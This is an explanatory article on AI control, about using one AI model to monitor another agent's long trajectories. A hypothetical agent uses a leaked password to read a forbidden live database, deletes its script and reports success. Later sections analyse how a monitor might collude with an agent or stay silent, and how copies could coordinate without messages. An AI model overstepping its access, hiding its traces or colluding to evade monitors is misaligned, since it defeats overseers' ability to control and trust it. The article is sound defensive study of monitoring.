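# Untrusted monitoring of multi-step AI agents and their chains of thought

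## How one AI monitors another over a long task

Untrusted monitoring uses one AI model to check the work of another when developers can't rule out that the checking model would deceive them too. It belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety that studies how to use powerful models safely even if some have aims of their own. The practice has developed around *agents*, which are AI models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files. An agent can work for hours or days with no person watching, and it leaves a record that few people would have the patience to read. Developers therefore give the record to a second model, the *monitor*, which reads part or all of it and scores how suspicious it is.

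Human reviewers could replace the AI monitor, but they do badly when there is a lot to check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command appeared. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped it only about 5% of the time. Anthropic published these numbers to promote the automated reviewer, and the testers would presumably have taken more care with their own code, but the gap is wide even after a large discount for that.

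### A task of 200 steps

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's billing program to a new kind of database. The agent must rewrite the code and get every automated test to pass. It may use only a test copy of the customer data and must not access the live database.

The agent takes about 200 steps. In each one it writes its reasoning, takes an action and receives a result. It spends the first 40 or so reading code, and at step 58 it opens an old settings file that happens to contain a password for the live database. It needed the file, so nothing is wrong yet. It rewrites code until step 130, runs the tests, and finds that three fail because the test copy of the database lacks certain old invoices. At step 134 it reasons that the live database has those invoices, and that reading a few of them hardly counts as using it. At step 135 it writes a short script to "refresh the test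 data". At step 152 it runs the script, which logs in to the live database with the password from step 58 and copies the invoices out. At step 171 it deletes the script along with some other temporary files. At step 200 it accurately reports that the work is complete and all tests pass.

The *trajectory* of an agent's run is the full record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and tool outputs. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers.

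Most of these steps would look ordinary on their own, since programmers routinely open settings files, write small scripts and clean up afterwards. A reader can see the breach only by connecting step 152 with step 58 and an instruction given at the start. OpenAI ran into this problem with a model built for very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to the model after it behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured, then added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it unfolds.

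### From a score to a flag

A monitor is usually a language model with written instructions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot misconduct in a planned course of action, tells the monitor to write out its thoughts and then give a score from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable, 0 means certainty that it has not, and 50 means the monitor has no idea. The paper suggests treating the score as a probability and asks for precise values, not just multiples of 5 or 10. Precise scores are useful because someone then has to set a threshold.

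That line is the threshold. If the developers set it at 60, every trajectory with a score of 60 or more raises a flag. Say that the company runs 10,000 tasks in a month and that the agent breaks a rule in 20 of them. The counts (also invented) might come out like this:

| | Trajectories with misbehaviour (20) | Harmless trajectories (9,980) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at a threshold of 60 | 16 | 100 |
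| Not flagged at 60 | 4 | 9,880 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 30 | 19 | 998 |
| Not flagged at 30 | 1 | 8,982 |

The *catch rate* is the share of trajectories with misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags. At the higher threshold of 60, the monitor flags 16 of the 20 trajectories with misbehaviour (80%) and 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones (about 1%). Only 16 of the 116 flags are correct, because misbehaviour is so rare that even a small false positive rate produces more false flags than real ones. Lowering the threshold to 30 raises the catch rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 10%, so reviewers have to open 1,017 flagged trajectories to find 19 bad ones.

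Accuracy is a misleading summary when harmful trajectories are this rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.8% of these trajectories correctly. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, instead multiplies the catch rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. On this measure, a monitor that never flags anything scores 0, random guessing scores 0.25, and the monitor in the table scores about 0.79 at a threshold of 60. At a threshold of 30 it scores about 0.86, but this is an improvement only for a company that can handle nearly nine times as much human review.

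After a monitor flags activity, people usually examine it, judge whether it is concerning and decide on a response, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI. A second automated filter may screen the flags first. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, mentions one that removes false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to human reviewers. Such a filter can also discard correct flags, so the catch rate measured at the monitor is an upper limit on what the whole system catches. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts the company constructs to contain harmful actions) but not how many of those transcripts reach a person.

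### Reviewing afterwards and stopping the agent

In offline, or asynchronous, monitoring, the monitor reviews a run after it has finished. If it reads the billing trajectory the next morning, the invoices have already left the live database. The delay can be much longer. In August 2026, Anthropic identified a security incident from January of that year in a set of transcripts that an earlier search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Offline review lets the monitor read the complete run, and developers can return to old records with a better model or a better question.

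A blocking monitor sits between the agent and its tools. The one described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* checks each action before it runs, except for types of action that the system allows automatically. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision first and reasons at length only about actions that the quick pass would block. The quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from real use. Adding the slower pass cut this to 0.4%, but the full system let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions.

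With an error rate of 0.4% per action, a monitor that checked all 200 actions of the billing task would have a better than even chance of wrongly blocking at least one, assuming its errors were independent. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer route. The system stops the agent and calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

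OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its work with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine, and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, because the model's requests may look harmless.

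The whole-trajectory monitor that OpenAI added for its long-running model falls between these arrangements. It can pause a session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. In the billing task, a pause at step 151 would protect the data, but a pause at step 153 would only limit what the agent does with it.

### What the monitor gets to read

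Guan and colleagues distinguish three views that a monitor can have of the same run.

- **Chain of thought only.** The monitor reads the reasoning without any tool calls, tool results or final answer. In the billing task it would find the remark at step 134 about the live database, but could not check whether the agent went through with it.
- **Actions only.** The monitor reads the tool calls, their results and the final answer. It would see the script and the login, without the passage in which the agent reasoned its way past the instruction.
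- **Everything.** The monitor reads the entire trajectory.

They write that OpenAI generally uses the full view in practice. They use the actions-only view as a baseline for how much monitoring would still be possible if models stopped reasoning in readable text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass each piece of text through the same layers several times, uses the same three views and finds that the actions-only view is by far the weakest for those models.

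Deployed monitors do not always fit this scheme. The blocking monitor in Anthropic's coding tool receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own prose because an agent can write a justification that might persuade the monitor. Step 134 contains such a justification, and it is not obvious in advance whether a monitor that reads it would treat it as incriminating or accept it.

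*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from what it observes, a definition from Guan and colleagues that *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also adopts. It depends on both the agent and the monitor, so an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. *Controllability* is how far a model can shape its chain of thought on demand while still doing the task. A model with high controllability could do the billing task without writing anything like step 134. The title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests that today's models have little controllability.

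### Why developers use monitors they cannot vouch for

A *trusted monitor* is a model, usually a weaker one, that its developers judge unable or very unlikely to deceive them deliberately. An *untrusted monitor* is capable enough that they cannot rule out that it would hide misbehaviour. The labels depend on the developers' judgement and the evidence they had for it, so the same model could move from one group to the other without changing.

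A trusted monitor may not understand the work it is checking. To spot the breach in the billing task, a monitor has to work out that the script takes its password from the file at step 58 and that this password opens the live database, and it has to remember that the developer ruled that database out. A weak model may fail to connect these facts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested many monitors on the same agent and found that larger, more capable models generally did better. Trębacz and colleagues likewise report that more powerful models are better at detecting risk and at telling what the user intended. Ideally, OpenAI says, weaker, trusted monitors would be able to oversee stronger agents.

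Developers tend to use a strong model as the monitor, and the strong models they have are often closely related to the agent. The blocking monitor in Anthropic's coding tool was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it monitored other Claude models. OpenAI also uses its own models to monitor its coding trajectories and, according to IT Brief UK, has monitored tens of millions of them. In the extreme case, the monitor is a second copy of the agent.

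### Three reasons for a missed warning

Suppose the monitor reads the whole billing trajectory and gives it a score of 12, so the trajectory isn't flagged and nobody reviews it. The low score has at least three quite different possible explanations.

The monitor may have failed to connect the script to the password, because the script was one of dozens and the password had appeared almost a hundred steps earlier.

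The monitor may also have noticed the login and judged it acceptable. If its training was much like the agent's, it may agree that reading a few invoices does not really count as using the live database. It may also be too lenient on work that resembles its own. One form of this is *self-attribution bias*, in which a model rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. In these cases the monitor is making an error of judgement, not concealing anything. Similar errors happen in practice. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its coding monitor had let through, it found that in most cases the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. This does not show that the monitor's similarity to the agent caused the errors, since an unrelated model or a person could make the same mistakes.

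A missing warning is *collusion* only if the monitor recognised the breach and withheld the warning on purpose, because it favours the agent or shares its aim.

An observer sees the same score of 12 in all three cases. The reasoning that the monitor writes before its score may help to tell them apart, although a monitor that hides a warning could presumably write an innocent explanation. Synthetic attacks can be used to estimate how often the monitor fails to warn, but not why. If the monitor colludes, that estimate applies to real work only if the monitor treats a staged breach the way it would treat a real one.

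The remedy depends on why the monitor failed to flag a problem. If it overlooked the problem, a more capable monitor should notice more. If it shared the agent's leniency, a monitor from another developer, or one with stricter instructions, may not share it. If it was colluding with the agent, a more capable monitor could make matters worse, because the capability that lets it follow all 200 steps may also let it judge when silence would go undetected.

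## Theory: what an agent and its monitor need in order to collude

Economists studied dishonest supervisors long before AI models were used as monitors. Their standard setting has three parties: an agent who does the work, a *principal* who wants it done, and a *supervisor* who watches the agent because the principal can't. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives examples such as a foreman who supervises a worker for a manager, and a PhD adviser who supervises a student for the economics profession. In untrusted monitoring, the developer is the principal and the monitor is the supervisor.

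Tirole's running example is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the owner knows about every payment among the three, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer the same wage whatever the report. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on what the engineer finds.

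Secret payments prevent this from working. An engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by understating the faults, so even a small bribe is enough. The owner could pay the engineer less for reporting many faults, hoping that the engineer would pass the penalty on to the worker, but then the two do best by reporting few faults and sharing the money. The owner can't get the information at any price and might as well not hire an engineer, though Tirole says that this is an extreme case. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later observes something related to the quality of the parts, such as customer complaints, and can tie the engineer's pay to it.

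### The price of an honest report

Economists later assumed that a secret payment loses some of its value on the way, which gives a simple condition for honest reporting. Suppose the supervisor has proof that the agent broke a rule, and can hide the proof but not forge it. If the principal sees the proof, the agent loses 100. This loss is the agent's *stake*, and the most the agent would pay for silence. Because the two must disguise the bribe or make it in favours, suppose only 60% of its value reaches the supervisor. The largest bribe the agent would pay is then worth 60 to the supervisor, so the principal has to offer at least 60 for a report.

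Now the principal audits 10% of the cases in which the supervisor reported nothing, and imposes a penalty of 200 if the supervisor hid proof. A supervisor who hides proof therefore loses 20 on average, so a reward of 40 is enough. This assumes that the auditor always finds the hidden proof. If the auditor found it half the time, the required reward would fall only to 50.

Finally, suppose the supervisor wants the agent to succeed, bribe or no bribe, and values that success at 50. Silence is now worth 60 − 20 + 50, and the principal has to pay 90. In general, the supervisor reports when

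*w* ≥ *kS* − *pF* + *v*

where *w* is the reward for a report, *S* the agent's stake, *k* the share of a bribe that reaches the supervisor, *p* the chance that an audit exposes the silence, *F* the penalty, and *v* the value that the supervisor places on the agent's success. The principal can work on any of these terms. Economic models of collusion often have the principal accept a smaller output in order to shrink the stake, and a developer who keeps the live password out of the agent's reach is doing something similar.

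The condition assumes that the supervisor is indifferent to risk and cannot invent a violation. If the supervisor could invent violations, a reward of 90 for every report would produce many false ones. Economists call evidence that a supervisor can hide but not forge *hard information*. The login at step 152 of the billing task is hard information, because anyone can check the log once the monitor points to it. A suspicion score of 12 is *soft information*, because it is a judgement and the monitor could have chosen any score.

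Soft information makes collusion harder to prevent, and economists' work on it bears directly on copies. The revelation principle, a standard theorem, lets a principal design rules under which everybody reports truthfully. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, point out that for groups, the theorem assumes either that members can't enforce deals among themselves or that the principal can prevent such deals at no cost. They dropped this assumption and let members collude while each still had private information. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, applied this approach to a supervisor and an agent. In their model, the supervisor proposes a secret deal without knowing exactly what the agent's work costs. The agent may misstate that cost, and this makes bargaining harder, which can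 leave the pair with a poor deal and benefits the principal.

If the supervisor knows the agent's costs exactly, the friction disappears, the two act as one party, and the supervisor's reports become worthless to the principal. A supervisor who knows nothing is also worthless, so the most useful one has partial knowledge. A monitor that is a copy of the agent is plausibly close to the fully informed supervisor, since it has unusually good grounds for predicting what the agent will do. The analogy is loose, because the model concerns production costs and lets the supervisor make binding secret contracts. The result also depends on the information being soft, meaning that the supervisor can forge it. When the supervisor can't forge the evidence, better information helps the principal even if the two may collude. This is a reason to make a monitor cite the steps behind its score, although a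 citation requirement does nothing about a monitor that reports no problem and therefore cites no steps.

### What changes when the supervisor is a model

An agent can't pay its monitor money, but that prevents bribery only if the agent has no favour to offer either. Tirole found that most secret payments between people are not money. For example, a foreman who covers for his workers has less trouble in the workshop, and defence contractors give jobs to the officials they have dealt with. It is hard to say what favour an agent could offer a monitor that reads one transcript, gives a score and stops running. If there is none, the bribe term *kS* is zero.

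Rewards also work differently. Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour on many examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Once in use, a monitor usually gets no score for its verdicts, and its weights stay the same between calls. A reward of 60 is therefore closer to a measure of how strongly past training favoured reporting over silence than to an offer the monitor considers while reading a transcript. Similarly, auditing a deployed monitor deters it only if developers caught and penalised silence during its training, or if the monitor infers that discovery could lead to retraining or replacement and is disposed to avoid that.

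The last term, *v*, becomes much more important. A supervisor who already wants what the agent wants needs no bribe, so the principal has no payment to intercept or negotiation to overhear. In the example without the bribe but with the same audit, a monitor that values the agent's success at 50 still requires a reward of 30. If it values that success at the full 100, it requires 80, twice what the principal had to pay a bribed supervisor who didn't value the agent's success.

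Copies of a model don't automatically have a common aim in this sense. If each copy is disposed to get a high score on its own task, an agent scored on making the tests pass and a monitor scored on catching violations have conflicting aims, even with identical weights. They have a common aim if both are disposed to bring about the same outcome in the world, such as the migration succeeding or later versions of the model keeping its present values. So *v* may be anywhere from zero to very large for two copies.

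A monitor could also collude by not reading closely. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who misreports what it found from one who takes a payment in advance and stops supervising. They find that the principal can sometimes ignore the advance deal, depending on how likely supervision is to yield information at low cost. Reading 200 steps closely takes a fair amount of compute. A monitor that skimmed the billing trajectory would have no knowledge of wrongdoing to hide, so its score of 12 would be sincere.

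### Coordinating without a message

Two parties can share an aim and still not know what each should do to achieve it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking 42 people to pick heads or tails, knowing that they would win only if a partner they couldn't talk to picked the same. Heads was the choice of 36 of them. Two people drawn at random from such a group would match about 75% of the time, against 50% if everyone had flipped a coin. Heads was a *focal point*, an option that each person picks because it stands out and because they expect it to stand out to the other person.

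What stands out to an agent depends on its background. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that agents built from the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same focal point. In the extreme case, two copies of a model that receive the same question and pick words without randomness give the same answer every time.

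However, an agent and its monitor receive different questions. The agent is told to migrate a database, while the monitor is told to look for violations. Their coordination problems also differ, because the agent moves first. By the time the monitor reads the billing trajectory, the agent has already copied the invoices, so a monitor that favours the agent can see the breach and give it a low score without having to guess anything.

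The agent has to guess whether the monitor will report it. Suppose its stake of 100 is a gain of 20 if the breach goes unreported and a loss of 80 if the monitor reports it. The breach is then worth the risk only if the chance that the monitor stays silent is above 80%. An agent that knows nothing about its monitor has little basis for such confidence, but one that knows the monitor is a copy of itself can ask what it would do in the monitor's place. If its answer is reliable, it knows what human conspirators would have to talk to each other to learn.

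Experiments would have to show how reliable the answer is. A model's prediction of its own behaviour under different instructions could easily be wrong, and an agent often won't know which model is monitoring it. But the prediction doesn't have to be perfect if the gain is large or the penalty is small. With a gain of 80 and a loss of 20, a 20% chance that the monitor stays silent would be enough to break even.

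### How repetition holds a deal together

A monitor and an agent with different aims could still collude if each gained from the other's cooperation. People who make secret deals can't enforce them in court, and Tirole suggests that they usually keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again.

Two inspectors check each other's work every week. If both keep quiet about what they find, each gets 3. If only one reports, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. In any single week, an inspector does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But suppose each follows a policy of keeping quiet until the other reports, and reporting every week after that.

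Whether the policy works depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain next week counts compared with the same gain today. It also takes in the chance that there won't be a next week. Permanent silence is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An inspector who reports now gets 5 this week and 1 in every later week, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Silence is at least as good when

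3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

When δ is 0.9, silence is worth 30 and betrayal 14, but when δ is 0.2, silence is worth 3.75 and betrayal 5.25. A high δ makes the deal possible but not certain, because two inspectors who already report each other every week also have no reason to stop.

A monitor with no memory between calls can't follow this policy. It has no record of whether the other party kept quiet last time, so it can't punish a betrayal, and each call is like a single week. Idowu and colleagues list several conditions for stable collusion, including a small group that interacts repeatedly, participants who can see what the others do, and a believable punishment for cheating. The memoryless monitor doesn't meet at least the last two.

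Copies of the same model, and models that developers train together, can get around this. If a copy reasons that its twin will make the same choice it does, it compares a payoff of 3 if both stay silent with 1 if both report, and keeps quiet even in a single round. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, but a model might act on it anyway. Training can also provide the repeated rounds that deployment lacks. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which simple learning programs set prices against one another over many rounds. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being programmed to do so, because their learned settings retained the effects of earlier rounds. A developer who trained an agent and its monitor together, on a score that both could raise by cooperating, might get a similar result.

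A long shared record gives a monitor some memory within a run, but the number of decisions the monitor makes matters more than the record's length. A monitor that reads all 200 steps of the billing task and gives one score makes one decision, while a monitor that rules on each action and can reread its earlier rulings makes up to 200 and can see how the agent behaved after each. If the run has a 99.5% chance of continuing after every step, it lasts 200 steps on average, and δ can be as high as 0.995. If it lasts two steps on average, δ is at most 0.5, which is the borderline in the inspectors' game.

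Collusion is harder to sustain if both the agent and the monitor know which step is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate at that step, so the threat of losing future cooperation does not deter defection at the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Tirole notes that cooperation can survive a known end when the parties are uncertain about each other, so a fixed limit on the number of steps would not rule out collusion.

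The agent must also be able to tell whether the monitor kept the agreement. Tirole considers this a reason for supervisors to side with the people below them. The worker knows what the engineer saw and can judge whether the report was a favour, while the owner would need a long time to learn whether the engineer was loyal. An agent under a blocking monitor is in the worker's position because it learns immediately whether an action went through. An agent under offline review can't respond to the verdict.

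It is unclear what the monitor gains from colluding. The agent gains from each approval, but the inspectors' game needs both parties to gain, and a monitor that gets nothing from the agent has no future benefit to lose by flagging it. Repeated interaction therefore seems to be a serious concern mainly where models swap roles or developers score them jointly. An ordinary monitor and agent could collude more simply by sharing an aim, which works just as well in a single call.

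### Many different systems, or many copies

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can use very capable systems to check one another because collusion among many of them would be fragile. Each participant has to expect the rest to keep quiet, which is harder when the systems differ in training, knowledge and tasks, and a single participant can ruin the scheme by reporting it. On this view, people who picture a group of AI systems uniting against their overseers are treating separate systems as if they were one.

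Adding monitors makes a report more likely unless they all always make the same choice. If ten monitors each independently keep quiet about a breach 90% of the time, at least one reports it about 65% of the time. If each keeps quiet only half the time, a report is almost certain. But if the ten are copies that always make the same choice and keep quiet 90% of the time, they report the breach only 10% of the time, the same as a single monitor.

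Untrusted monitoring is usually very different from what Drexler had in mind. There may be only two participants, the agent and a monitor from the same developer or even with the same weights, so few participants could expose collusion, and the two may well share a background. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend mixing architectures, training procedures and providers, and they cite a study in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models.

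The reply doesn't entirely defeat Drexler's case. Two copies still differ in their instructions and in what they have seen, and the monitor is instructed to look for violations. If its training made it follow those instructions reliably, that difference alone would be enough to prevent collusion. Models from different developers can also be less different than they seem. Companies train on much of the same public text, so their models may find the same things salient, though this gives the models no particular reason to share a goal. A monitor from another company reduces the risk more when the worry is loyalty to a particular model family than when it is a habit both models learned from common data.

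### Remedies that work on people

Idowu and colleagues review the methods human institutions have long used to break up collusion and consider which might transfer to AI. Many of these methods correspond to terms in the condition for honest reporting.

Sanctions raise the penalty *F*. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a price-fixing cartel. With AI models, developers can lower a colluding model's training score, take away its tools or remove it from service. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together, and a sufficiently large penalty for charging above the market average almost eliminated the effect. Retraining a monitor changes every future copy of it, which makes sanctions stronger than they are for people. Sanctions are weaker in other ways, because a developer can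 slightly modify a model and release it with a clean record, and investigators struggle to trace a collusive outcome to a particular agent or piece of training. A model that is penalized only when auditors catch it staying silent may also learn to stay silent where they won't notice.

Leniency gives a colluder a reason to confess before the others do. In the truck case, the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion. A developer could similarly favour an agent that reports its monitor, or a monitor that reports an attempt to recruit it. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* applies a related idea to a supervisor who could take a bribe from an agent. The two have to talk to agree on the bribe, and the supervisor may learn something about the agent's productivity from the conversation. If the principal pays the supervisor to report that information,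 the agent will refuse to negotiate.

Leniency seems to carry over worst to copies of one model. It works by setting the colluders' interests against each other, but a monitor that shares the agent's aim has no conflicting interest. The copies also don't negotiate, so the monitor has no negotiations to disclose. Idowu and colleagues add that an AI system may take part in a collusive pattern without representing it as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. Leniency is more promising for models with separate interests, and the risk of false reports is manageable if each report has to name the step at which the violation happened.

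Audits raise *p*, and random audits help because a colluder can't tell in advance which cases will go unchecked. When misbehaviour is rare, though, they require a lot of reading for each bad case found. The company in the earlier example had 10,000 tasks a month, and a threshold of 60 left 9,884 trajectories unflagged, four of them bad. Auditing a random 10% of these would mean reading about 988 trajectories on top of the 116 that reviewers already read, and on average it would find fewer than one of the four. The audit would be useful as a deterrent, but a deployed model may not respond to deterrence as an employee does. However, auditors can rerun a model on the same record with one detail changed, which they can't do with a person.

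Separating roles keeps people from controlling their supervisor. Idowu and colleagues suggest that a team that trains agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. This applies directly to untrusted monitoring because it concerns people. Separating the models requires more than giving them different instructions, because two copies of a model in different roles still have the same weights.

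Organisations also move supervisors around. Tirole mentions mobile civil servants, outside consultants and anonymous journal referees, who have little time or opportunity to build a relationship with those they judge. A memoryless monitor already starts afresh with every call, so rotation adds little unless the replacement comes from a different model family. Hiding from the monitor which model produced a transcript could help more, although the monitor might work it out if it recognised its own writing style.

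Tirole's most drastic remedy is to take away the supervisor's discretion. He argues that organisations become bureaucracies partly because it is easier to verify that a foreman applied a fixed rule than that he used good judgement. In the billing task, a few lines of ordinary code could flag every connection to the live database. That code has no aim in common with the agent, and it would have caught step 152. But such rules only cover violations that somebody anticipated, and developers turned to AI monitors because so many violations are hard to specify.

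All of these remedies require someone to recognise collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe the central difficulty as distinguishing coordination from correlation. Models with the same training data or similar architectures will often behave alike without cooperating. The score of 12 for the billing trajectory could reflect shared leniency or deliberate silence. Idowu and colleagues suggest testing whether a pattern persists when auditors disrupt communication between agents. Cartel investigators can hope to find an email or the minutes of a meeting, but copies that share an aim may not be communicating, which would leave auditors with nothing to find or disrupt.

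The condition for honest reporting suggests another test, which is to vary the monitor's beliefs about the terms in that condition. A colluding monitor should report more often if it believes that an audit is likely, and less often if it believes that the agent is a copy of itself. A monitor that sincerely considers the action harmless has less reason to change its verdict. But an honest monitor may also respond to these beliefs, either by reading more carefully when it expects an audit or, through self-attribution bias, by being more lenient towards work it takes to be its own. A capable colluder may escape detection if it realises that the announcement of an audit is part of a test.

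## Theory: how evidence adds up over many steps

Even an honest monitor makes mistakes, and a long run gives it many chances to make them. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor judges each step separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. The chance that it flags nothing in a harmless run of 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so about 63% of such runs would have at least one false flag. To bring that down to 5%, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate per step twentyfold, to about 0.005%.

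This arithmetic assumes that false flags at different steps are independent. They probably cluster, because a monitor that wrongly flags an unusual codebase at step 10 may well flag it again at step 400. The same number of false flags would then fall on fewer runs, so the chance of at least one in a run would be lower than 63%. With the 0.005% rate, that chance is at most 5% over 1,000 steps even if false flags cluster, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

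A stricter threshold also misses more violations. Suppose the scores of harmless steps follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of them within one *standard deviation* of the average. A threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the average flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and a threshold at 3.9 flags 0.005%. If the scores of violations follow the same curve shifted up by 4 standard deviations, the monitor catches 82% of violations at the looser threshold and 54% at the stricter one.

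Developers can measure whole runs instead of guessing how mistakes cluster. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) counts an alarm at any step of a harmless run as a false alarm for the entire run. It finds the highest suspicion score in each harmless test run, then sets the threshold so that few of those scores cross it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a single threshold on whole runs in much the same way.

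### Small signs over many steps

A long run also gives the monitor more evidence. Suppose an agent copies slightly more customer data than it needs at each of 100 steps, so that each step scores 0.3 standard deviations worse than normal. No step stands out, because about 38% of harmless steps score at least that badly. Over 100 steps, the shifts add up to 30 single-step standard deviations. Random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 10. The total is therefore 3 of its own standard deviations worse than normal, and only about one harmless run in 740 would score that badly by chance.

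In this example, a monitor that flags any single step above the 0.1% threshold would catch 23% of the bad runs and wrongly flag 9.5% of the harmless ones. If it added up the scores instead, it would catch about 95% of the bad runs at the same rate of false flags. OpenAI has reported a real case in which acceptable steps led to an unacceptable outcome.

Adding up scores can hide a single extreme step. If one step in a run of 1,000 scores 5 standard deviations above normal and the rest are ordinary, the total rises by only 0.16 of its own standard deviations. A threshold on single steps would probably catch that step, so an overseer has reason to use both methods.

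Both methods would miss the breach in the billing task if the monitor scored each step on its own, because only the combination of steps is incriminating. The monitor has to judge each step in light of all the earlier ones, but experiments have shown that monitors can fail on long transcripts.

### The likelihood ratio and Wald's test

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the agent is misbehaving than if it isn't. If 6% of steps in bad runs touch a file outside the project, against 2% in harmless runs (both figures are invented), then touching such a file has a likelihood ratio of 3. A step that doesn't touch one has a ratio of 94/98, or about 0.96, which is very slight evidence that the run is harmless.

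If the steps are independent within each type of run, the ratios multiply, so four steps with a ratio of 3 each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If they aren't independent, the overseer can still multiply, but must work out each ratio given the earlier steps. For example, logging in to a database may have a ratio near 1 in general, but a very high one when the developer has prohibited its use.

The overseer then has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Factory inspectors face the same decision when they test a batch of parts one at a time. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule for it, which updates the ratio after every observation and stops when it crosses either of two thresholds. The thresholds follow from the error rates that the overseer is willing to accept, a choice that Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses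 of Action*, leaves to the investigator. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of bad runs missed, then approximately:

- flag the run when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α
- clear the run when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, read another step.

With α at 0.1% and β at 20%, the overseer flags a run at a ratio of 800 and clears it at 0.2.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with the same error rates. In the example with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations per step, a test that reads a fixed number of steps would need about 172 to reach these error rates. Wald's test would need an average of roughly 112 steps if the agent is misbehaving and about 36 if it isn't.

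Clearing a run early is risky with agents because Wald's test assumes that a run is bad or harmless throughout, while an agent can work properly for hours before it breaks a rule. In the example with files outside the project, 39 ordinary steps in a row bring the ratio below 0.2. A monitor that applied the rule to the billing task could clear the agent before it opened the settings file at step 58. Sadhuka and colleagues leave out the lower threshold and accept a run only when it ends. Even then, a long harmless opening lowers the ratio, and later evidence has to offset that drop. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a remedy, the cumulative sum, which adds up the evidence but never lets the total fall below zero, so an agent can't build up credit before it misbehaves.

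It is less clear how much these refinements help with language models. Sadhuka and colleagues had a model estimate an agent's chance of success after each tool call, then compared a likelihood-ratio test on these estimates with a plain threshold. On a set of questions that require several facts, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the ratio test caught 78% of the failed runs and the plain threshold caught 36%. Part of the gap arose because the plain threshold stayed further below the permitted rate, raising false alarms on only 12% of successful runs, against 31% for the ratio test.

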